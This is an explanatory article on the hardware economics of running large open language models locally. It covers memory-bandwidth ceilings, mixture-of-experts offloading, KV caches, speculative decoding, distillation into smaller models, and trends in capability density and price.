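A computer can run a model that is too big for its graphics card by keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, which is called offloading. This lets machines that cost far less than a data-centre server run very large models. But it is slow, because the processor must reread a large part of the weights for every token, and ordinary memory delivers data much more slowly than VRAM.

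### The bandwidth bound

When a model generates text, each weight it uses takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per token. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the processor does four operations for every byte it reads. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares this with a typical desktop or server processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but reads only about 50 GB a second from memory. Such a processor would need 20 operations per byte to stay busy, so with four it spends most of its time waiting for data.

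Graphics cards have much faster memory, but they also have far more computing power, so they wait too. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on writing speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre card that reads 2,039 GB per second. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits, so a single user can get at most about 145 tokens per second. The card's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 tokens per second.

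Actual speeds are lower than the ceiling, sometimes much lower. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports that a small model on an RTX 3090 gaming card reached about 63% of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, NVIDIA's L4 card used about 81% of its bandwidth and the much faster H100 only 27%. The main processor has to start each of the many small computations needed to produce a token, and a faster graphics card doesn't shorten that work. The ceiling is therefore a better guide to ordinary hardware than to the most expensive cards.

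### Mixture-of-experts models

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. If it were a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the processor would have to read all 407 GB of its 4-bit weights each time. Even a machine that reads 1,200 GB per second could then generate no more than three tokens per second.

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of its weights usually sit in one part of each layer, the feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many separate ones, the experts. For every token, each of these layers goes through four steps:

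1. A small network called the gate gives every expert a score.
2. The software picks a fixed number of experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token independently.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, and experts with higher scores count for more.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. The experts the gate chooses among are called routed experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while Kimi K2 uses eight of 384, according to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026).

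The gate chooses experts again for every token, so the computer has to keep all of them available. Modern models use their experts almost equally often (Zhong, Wang and Chen, 2026, *Apto*), so a user can't cover most tokens by putting a few popular experts on the graphics card. A card with room for a tenth of the experts will have the right one only about a tenth of the time.

The memory a model needs thus depends on its total parameters, and the amount of memory it reads per token depends on its active parameters. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, show that recent models have grown towards a trillion total parameters while using fewer of them per token. Generating 20 tokens per second with such a model takes about 1 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Developers adopted this design mainly to make large models cheaper to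 train and serve. It also suits machines with plenty of slow, cheap memory, which private users can buy more easily than data-centre cards.

### The ceiling for GLM-5.2

At 4 bits, GLM-5.2's active parameters come to:

40 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 21.6 GB read per token

The table below divides the bandwidth of several kinds of memory by this figure. Apple (2026) gives 1.2 TB per second for the Mac Studio with its M5 Ultra chip. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* gives the bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in a small AI desktop called the DGX Spark. Wang and colleagues' server reads 1,228 GB per second through 24 memory channels, or about 51 GB per second per channel, and an ordinary desktop has two channels. The makers of WASTE, a program for running models from disk, measured the disk speeds and posted them on Moonshot AI's Hugging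 Face page for Kimi K3.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 data-centre card | 2,039 | 94 |
| Server memory, 24 channels | 1,228 | 57 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | 1,200 | 56 |
| RTX 3090 gaming card | 936 | 43 |
| DGX Spark | 273 | 13 |
| Ordinary desktop memory, two channels | 102 | 4.7 |
| Fast internal solid-state disk | 12.8 | 0.6 |
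| External USB drive | 0.94 | 0.04 |

These figures don't account for whether the model fits in memory. Only the server and the 512 GB Mac Studio can hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits on their own. Either graphics card would have to be combined with many others, and the ceilings in the table assume that the cards work one after another, each on its own layers. Cards that split the work within each layer can run faster.

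A speed of 4.7 tokens per second is close to human reading speed. At 0.6 tokens per second, a 300-word answer takes about 11 minutes, and from the USB drive it would take two and a half hours.

### How offloading works

The simplest kind of offloading splits the model by layers. The free program llama.cpp, which made LLaMA run on laptops in 2023, puts as many layers as fit on the graphics card and leaves the others in ordinary memory, where the main processor computes them. The two times add up:

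time per token = bytes read from VRAM ÷ VRAM bandwidth + bytes read from ordinary memory ÷ its bandwidth

Suppose the RTX 3090 in a desktop could hold half of the 21.6 GB that GLM-5.2 reads for each token. Reading that half would take about 0.01 seconds, and reading the other half from ordinary memory would take about 0.11 seconds. The desktop could then generate up to 8.5 tokens per second, compared with 4.7 without the card. A faster card would barely help, because reading from ordinary memory takes almost all the time.

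Copying the missing weights to the card whenever it needs them is usually worse than doing the arithmetic on the main processor. Zhong and colleagues found that a graphics card took 13.6 times as long on average to process an expert when it first had to fetch the weights from ordinary memory. Most newer programs therefore keep at least some of the experts in ordinary memory and run them on the main processor.

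KTransformers, a program built for mixture-of-experts models, splits the weights by how often the model uses them. The attention weights and shared experts, which every token uses, go on the graphics card. The routed experts, which make up most of the model's size, stay in ordinary memory. Each token uses only a few of them, so the main processor can run them reasonably fast.

A model too big for ordinary memory can stay on disk. The software then keeps the always-used weights in memory and reads the chosen experts from disk for each token. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives a formula for the time this takes:

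t ≈ max(S/β, t_arith) + S_st/β_st

Here S is the number of bytes of weights the model uses per token, β is the memory bandwidth, and t_arith is the time for the arithmetic. S_st is the number of bytes that have to come from disk, and β_st is the disk's speed. The last term dominates, so programs that stream from disk try to reduce S_st by keeping recently used experts in spare memory in case the next token needs them again. WASTE measured this reuse in a 48-billion-parameter model and found that about a third of the experts were the same from one token to the next. It predicts less reuse in models with more and smaller experts, such as Kimi K3, which has 896 per layer.

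### Measured speeds

| Model | Weights | Machine | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 4 bits | Server with two RTX 5090 cards | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 8 bits | Same server | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 8 bits | Same server | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 4 bits | Mac Studio (M3 Ultra), 512 GB | 6.7 to 10.9 |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion | 2 bits | Earlier Mac Studio, 256 GB | 3 to 9 |
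| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quantized | Mac Studio (M2 Ultra), 192 GB | 18 to 28 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Quantized | MacBook Pro, 48 GB, from disk | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | About 3 bits | MacBook Pro, 64 GB, from disk | 0.32 to 0.34 |

The first three results come from Wang and colleagues, who wrote the offloading software KTransformers. It ran the 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 at 22 tokens per second, compared with 14 for a variant of llama.cpp, so better software raised the speed by more than half without any change to the model. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, but at 4 bits it needs 404 GB, almost the same as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 should run at a broadly similar speed. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai lists KTransformers among the programs that can run GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

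Wang and colleagues describe their hardware as consumer-grade, but it has two AMD server processors and 1.15 TB of memory. Its two RTX 5090s alone cost at least $10,000 at autumn 2026 prices. They estimate that ordinary memory costs about $3 per gigabyte, a tenth of the price of the memory on data-centre cards. At that price, their 1.15 TB would cost about $3,500, though memory has become much more expensive since 2025. They expect writing speed to be roughly proportional to memory bandwidth. If so, an ordinary desktop, with two memory channels instead of 24, would write about 2.3 tokens per second, but few ordinary desktops can take the 400 GB of memory needed.

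Offloading also slows down when other programs need the main processor. When Zhong and colleagues used KTransformers to run a small Qwen model on a PC alongside a demanding job, each token took 3.64 times as long as it did without the other job. Coding agents cause this problem themselves because they keep running other software. In one recording, an agent's tools went from using 2.2% of the processor to 96.1% in under a second. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that queues each layer's experts and assigns the next one to whichever processor finishes first. It ran coding agents twice as fast on average as earlier programs.

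The Mac Studio avoids offloading because all of its memory is fast. SomeOddCodeGuy's *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3* reports that in April 2025 the machine generated 10.9 tokens per second with about 4,700 tokens of text and 6.7 with about 12,700. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* gives the M3 Ultra machine's price as $10,000. Its successor has 50% more bandwidth, which would raise the faster result to about 16 tokens per second, but the 512 GB version costs $22,299. Tom's Hardware tested a 256 GB machine with the best M5 Ultra chip. That machine sold for $12,300 in November 2026, with a wait of 13 to 15 weeks.

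The speeds reported for GLM-5.2 in Newkirk's *GLM-5.2* look low. At 2 bits the model reads about 13 GB per token, so a machine with the M3 Ultra's bandwidth of roughly 800 GB per second can generate at most a little over 60 tokens per second. Newkirk published the figures two days after the model's release, when the software had had little time to mature.

Somewhat smaller models run comfortably. The programmer antirez, who wrote an inference engine for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, says 96 or 128 GB of memory is enough to run the model if most of the weights are stored at 2 bits and the sensitive ones at 8. The speeds in the table come from one user's test, relayed in 0dev's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Benchmarked on M2 Ultra Mac Using DwarfStar Inference Engine*. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports 55 to 66 tokens per second from a 122-billion-parameter model on a 128 GB MacBook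 Pro.

Owners of several Macs can also link them. Geerling pooled 1.5 TB of memory this way, enough for the largest open models, and Apple says four linked machines run models up to three times as fast as one.

Streaming from disk lets a laptop run even larger models, though rarely exactly the model the developer released. The programmer Dan Woods built Flash-MoE, which ran Qwen3.5 on a 48 GB MacBook Pro. InsiderLLM's *Your SSD Is the New GPU* (2026) reports that Flash-MoE kept only 5.5 GB of the 209 GB model permanently in memory and found about 71% of the experts it needed in spare memory, where the operating system had kept them. Willison's *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (2026) reports 5.5 tokens per second with the model quantized to 120 GB. But AI Beat's *397 billion parameters one laptop* (2026) notes that Woods used only four experts per token,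 whereas Qwen3.5 normally uses ten and a shared one. Dropping more than half the experts greatly reduces reading from disk but may well make the answers worse. Within days, Willison also reported the same model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

WASTE uses all the experts that Kimi K3 normally would. It stores them at 3 bits instead of the 4 bits Moonshot released, which adds some rounding error, and reads about 17 GB of them from disk per token. A 300-word answer takes around 20 minutes. Reading from the disk takes more than half of that time, and the disk was already running near its limit, so a better processor would make little difference. The same program ran a 48-billion-parameter model at almost 9 tokens per second with only 8 GB of memory.

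The cheapest private ways to run a frontier-sized open model at a usable speed still cost well over $10,000 in late 2026. A laptop running Kimi K3 can produce a few paragraphs an hour, which might be enough for a single important question but not for work that needs many attempts.

### Reading a long prompt

A model has to read the prompt before it can answer, and computing power usually matters more than bandwidth for this step. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the processor can read a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3, writing an answer requires roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading a prompt, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

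Macs have fast memory but less computing power than large graphics cards, so they read prompts more slowly. Hardware Corner ran the same 122-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro and on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card. With a 4,000-token prompt, the card wrote only 49% faster than the laptop but read the prompt 3.5 times as fast, at 3,055 tokens per second against 881. SomeOddCodeGuy's Mac Studio needed three and a half minutes to read about 12,400 tokens before it wrote anything. Apple says the M5 Ultra reads prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra, which could cut the wait to just under a minute.

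EXO Labs, a company that makes software for linking computers, got around the problem by connecting a DGX Spark to a Mac Studio. The Spark processed the prompt because it has more computing power, and the Mac generated the answer because it has more memory bandwidth. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* reports a 2.8-fold speedup for a small model with an 8,192-token prompt.

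Wang and colleagues found that copying weights to the graphics card speeds up the processing of long prompts, although it is wasteful when generating text. Their program loads one layer's experts onto the card, applies them to the whole prompt and discards them while the next layer's experts load. One RTX 5090 processed up to 1,200 tokens per second this way, and two processed over 1,800. A 32,000-token prompt takes less than 30 seconds, compared with an estimated 100 seconds for KTransformers, which does most of this work on the main processor.

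Agents depend heavily on prompt-reading speed because they keep reading files, web pages and tool output. Prompt reading was most of the work in the agent benchmark that Tom's Hardware used. Streaming from disk is close to useless for such tasks. WASTE reads Kimi K3's prompts at about half a token per second, so even a 2,000-token prompt takes over an hour.

### The growing KV cache

For every token it has read or written, a model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key and a value, which it consults when it writes later tokens. Together these lists form the KV cache. Models usually keep several sets of lists side by side, called heads. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache at 16 bits per number, which comes to:

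cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

A model built like Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds 131,072 bytes to the KV cache. The cache takes up 0.5 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, and the larger figure is four times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits.

A large cache also slows the model down, because the processor must reread it for every token. On an RTX 3090, reading the 4.3 GB of weights alone would allow at most about 217 tokens per second. With a full 128,000-token cache, the maximum falls to 44. Large offloaded models slow down less. Wang and colleagues' program went from 28 tokens per second on short texts to 19 at 128,000 tokens.

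Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. This makes its cache a quarter of the size of the similar Llama 2 7B's. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, shrinks the cache further. It compresses each token's keys and values into one shorter list and stores only that list, which makes the cache roughly a tenth of the size it would be if every head had its own keys and values.

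The saving can be even greater in practice. SomeOddCodeGuy first ran DeepSeek V3 with software that didn't use latent attention, and the cache for 32,000 tokens took up 157 GB. Together with 404 GB of weights, that is too much for a 512 GB machine. SomeOddCodeGuy later reported in *Running Deepseek R1 0528* that, with newer software and a closely related model, the cache for 64,000 tokens took up barely 8 GB.

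Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads. In GLM-5.2, a small component called an indexer selects the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the layer reads only those. Four consecutive layers share one selection. Z.ai says this sharing cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the text is a million tokens long. Sparse attention saves less space than time, because the indexer may select any earlier token, so the whole cache has to stay available.

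Kimi K3 replaces the growing cache in some of its layers with a fixed-size summary, and keeps full attention in periodic layers so it can still retrieve exact details. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), this mix makes a million-token context practical.

The developer has to build all these designs into the model during training, or at least before release, but users can quantize the cache themselves. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache's size. Epoch AI's estimate that a 24 GB card can hold 27 billion parameters already assumes an 8-bit cache.

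### Speculative decoding

While a model generates text, its processor has unused computing capacity. Speculative decoding uses this capacity to check several tokens each time the processor reads the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in one pass, as if it were a short prompt, and computes what it would have generated at each position. The software keeps the draft up to the first token the large model rejects, and replaces that token with the large model's own choice. Done properly, this produces text of the same quality as the large model would produce alone.

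If the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others, one pass yields on average:

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each one, the model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The actual speedup is smaller because drafting also takes time. Many recent models have a built-in drafting component, known as multi-token prediction, so users don't have to find a suitable small model. Tom's Hardware used the one in Qwen 3.8 27B, and Newkirk reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 accepts drafts up to 20% longer than before.

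Mixture-of-experts models gain less from drafting, particularly when their weights come from slow memory, because each drafted token may need different experts. When WASTE processed 16 tokens of a prompt together, it needed 2.35 times fewer reads than handling them one by one, but still nearly seven times as many as for a single token. If the large model rejects most of a draft, much of the extra reading is wasted. Kimi K3's public weights also lack a drafting component, so someone would have to train one.

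### Why data centres stay cheaper

A company that serves many users can collect their requests into a batch, read each weight once and use it for the next token of every request. This is why *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives the A100 a ceiling of 145 tokens per second for one user and roughly 10,000 across a large enough batch. Batch size is limited because every user needs a separate KV cache and larger batches make each user wait longer. Mixture-of-experts models suit batching well. With hundreds of requests in a batch, nearly every expert has several tokens to process, so the company makes full use of the memory it has paid for.

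SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports that one of these AMD data-centre cards handled 1,622 tokens per second in total while each user got 50. The company puts the cost of such a card at about $1.50 an hour in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*:

$1.50 ÷ (1,622 × 3,600 tokens) ≈ $0.26 per million tokens

For GLM-5.3, the cost was about $0.10, with each user getting 223 tokens per second. The tests replay agent tasks, which usually contain far more input than output, so these figures probably understate the cost of output. They also leave out the provider's profit.

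If the $22,299 Mac Studio ran GLM-5.2 at its theoretical ceiling of 56 tokens per second, day and night for three years, it would produce about 5.3 billion tokens at $4.20 per million before electricity, barely below the hosts' price of $4.40. Real private machines run well below the ceiling and, with only one or a few users, sit idle most of the time, so their actual cost per token is several times higher. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, concedes that the price of such a machine would pay for several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription, but still recommends it enthusiastically.

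Someone who runs several agents at once can batch a few requests at home, but this helps little with a large offloaded model. Wang and colleagues got 21.5 tokens per second with one request, about 34 in total with two, and almost no more with six, which left each of the six requests with fewer than 6 tokens per second. The requests mostly use different experts, so the server has to read more weights for each one it adds. A dense model small enough to fit on a graphics card doesn't have this problem, because all its requests use the same weights. Its owner can batch them much as a data centre does until the KV caches fill the card.

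## How small models catch up with older frontier models

Quantization and offloading make an existing model easier to run, but neither lets GLM-5.2 run on a gaming card at a useful speed. Developers can also bring a capability to cheap hardware by training a new, smaller model that does what the old one did. In June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 31% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36%, and users rated its chat answers slightly higher than GPT-4's. Gemma 2 27B is small enough to fit on a 24 GB card at 4 bits. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2 27B, though OpenAI has never confirmed that figure.

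### How developers improve small models

The simplest way is to train for longer. A model's error in predicting text depends on its size and on how much text it has seen. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a common formula for this:

L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to data. More text shrinks the second term without making the model bigger, which is why Meta trained Llama 3 8B on so much of it. But the first term depends only on N, so an 8-billion-parameter model eventually gains little from more of the same text.

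Better training data also helps small models catch up. Developers filter out junk, repeat the most useful material and have large models write worked solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's training also included some distillation, so better data doesn't account for the whole improvement.

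Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns to copy the teacher's probability for every possible next token. For each position in the text, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. The loss is lowest when p and q match. The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, because ordinary text shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable.

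Distillation in the strict sense needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies rarely release in full for closed models. An outsider can instead collect a closed model's written answers and train on them as ordinary text, which people usually also call distillation. This lets part of a model's ability spread even while the developer keeps the weights secret. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

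In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 along with smaller models distilled from it, which were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
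| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits, compared with 404 GB for DeepSeek-R1, and keeps 87% of its teacher's GPQA score. The smallest student, more than 400 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, does well on MATH but gets barely a third of its teacher's score on AIME, so MATH results alone understate how much ability is lost. In Epoch AI's essay, the author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same general abilities.

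Reinforcement learning can improve a small model without a teacher if a program can check the answers, as with sums or code with tests. The model attempts each problem, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before a scaling step. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A small model therefore has to be able to solve some of the problems before this training starts, and distillation is a good way to get it to that point.

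Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Less than six months later, QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, scored 59%. The drawback is that reasoning models like QwQ-32B write long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the average output length of reasoning models grows fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models.

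### How far behind the best small models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long models that fit on one gaming GPU take to match the best models overall. It limited the small models to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best gaming GPU, and to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 arrived. It then fitted one trend line to the best small models by release date and another to the best models overall, and defined the lag as the average time between the two lines.

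| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 84% seven months earlier.

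The four measures aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena, which depends on users' preferences instead of right answers, shows by far the longest lag. But small models were catching up there too, with their ratings rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

The real lag could be somewhat longer than these figures. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Some scores came from the developers themselves, who tend to report slightly higher results than outside testers. The size limits also assume short texts. But the study left out models that need offloading or compression below 4 bits, and Epoch AI thinks including them would shorten the lag modestly.

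Part of the catching up came from hardware. EXAONE 4.0 32B exceeds the 28-billion-parameter limit for the RTX 4090, so it counts only because the RTX 5090 has more memory. For someone with a 24 GB card, the lag is probably longer.

### The small models of 2026

Epoch AI repeated in December 2025 that the lag was a year or less, but its measurements end in August 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is patchier. Developers have kept releasing models of this size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which came out in August 2026. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it for agents that run all the time on the user's own machine, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*. Its Apache 2.0 licence puts few restrictions on use. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the model needs 23.7 GiB at 4 bits, which fits easily on a 32 GB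 card but is slightly more than a 24 GB card offers. It would fit on the 24 GB card with a shorter text or a slightly smaller file.

Ellis, the programmer who runs a local Qwen model in his software company, compares Qwen 3.6 27B with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. In June 2026 the small model scored 77.2% and the closed model 88.6%. Qwen therefore failed on 22.8% of the problems, exactly twice Opus's 11.4%, though many people on social media concluded from the scores that local models were only about 12% behind.

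Progress has also been fast on machines with more memory than a gaming graphics card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run, using a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index whose scores aren't comparable with those in Epoch AI's study. The best score rose from 10 in May 2024, with Llama 3 70B, to 47 two years later, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash compressed mostly to 2 bits. Most of the rise came after March 2025, when the best score was only 14, and by October 2025 it had reached 33. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score 4.7 times as high doesn't mean that a model is 4.7 times as intelligent.

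### Capability density

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how much ability developers fit into each parameter. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

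To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text.
2. They fitted the formula for L above to these models' errors on the benchmark answers.
3. They used larger open models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts prediction error into a benchmark score.
4. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked backwards from its score to an error, and from the error to the size a reference model would need if its developer trained it on a trillion tokens.

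They did this for 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The highest density at any date followed a simple trend:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is time in days and A is about 0.007. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months, which is roughly twelvefold growth a year. Xiao and colleagues call this the densing law. Their example is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which in February 2024 matched or beat Mistral 7B, released four months earlier with about three times as many parameters.

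The exact rate is open to doubt for several good reasons. The largest reference model had 800 million parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. The S-shaped curve also flattens near the top, where a gain of a point or two on a benchmark produces a huge increase in effective size. Tuning a model to the five benchmarks will raise its measured density without making it more useful. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They also have a stake in the result because the same team released the MiniCPM models, according to Tsinghua University's notice of the research.

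Even if the rate was right for 2023 and 2024, it can't continue for long across all abilities. After two years of twelvefold annual improvement, a model with under 200 million parameters could replace one with 27 billion.

Xiao and colleagues also found that distilling a model, or pruning it by removing less useful weights, usually gave a smaller model with lower density than the original. This is compatible with DeepSeek's results, because density doesn't measure how useful a model is on a particular machine. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters and a twentieth of its effective size has half the density, but it is still the better model for a user whose card can hold only the student.

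### Why a falling price isn't a falling memory requirement

The price of using AI has fallen at a similar rate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games at different dates. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with a reasoning model from OpenAI. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

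How fast prices fall depends on the task and the age of the capability. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. They fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites another estimate, of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

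It is tempting to read 13-fold cheaper as 13-fold smaller, but a company's cost depends on other things as well:

cost per answer = tokens per answer × hourly cost of the machine ÷ tokens produced per hour

The price a company charges for using a model is the cost of running it plus the company's profit, or minus the loss it is willing to make. A company can therefore cut its price by having the model write shorter answers, buying faster chips, serving more users in each batch or accepting a lower profit, but none of these changes shrinks the weights file that a private user has to load.

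Some changes that lower the price of inference also raise the memory requirement. Suppose a developer replaces a dense model of 70 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has 700 billion in total and 20 billion active. The new model does less than a third of the arithmetic per token, so a data centre with many users can serve it more cheaply, but a private user needs ten times as much memory to run it. When the cheapest option is a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Luna, nobody outside the company can run it.

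The measured price trend also depends on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Each year, prices for the same model fell by about 10%, and quality-adjusted prices fell by about half. That is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline, probably in part because they track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. For someone running a model locally, the extra tokens take more time on their own machine.

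### Where small models fall short

Small models can outscore larger models on tests even when users prefer the larger models' answers. Microsoft's Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in December 2024, ahead of the 49% that OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored in May. But on LM Arena, which rates models by user preference, Phi 4 scored 1,258 and GPT-4o scored 1,343, which implies that users would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 62% of the time. Phi 4 even rated slightly below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored only 31% on GPQA Diamond. LM Arena has its own flaws, since people may reward a pleasant answer over a correct one.

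Other small models do better with users. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which affects lag estimates more than rankings. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of leakage, the ranking of models stayed almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated yearly change in price moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Leakage had changed the measured gaps between models while barely changing their order. A lag in months also depends on those gaps, so the estimate can be wrong even when the ranking is stable.

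**Factual knowledge.** A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can't work out the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store that fact in its weights. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research that puts a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If both models store the same number of bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 can hold about 28 times as many facts as a 27-billion-parameter model.

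Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists, and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active parameters did. Part of the large amount of memory these models need therefore stores facts.

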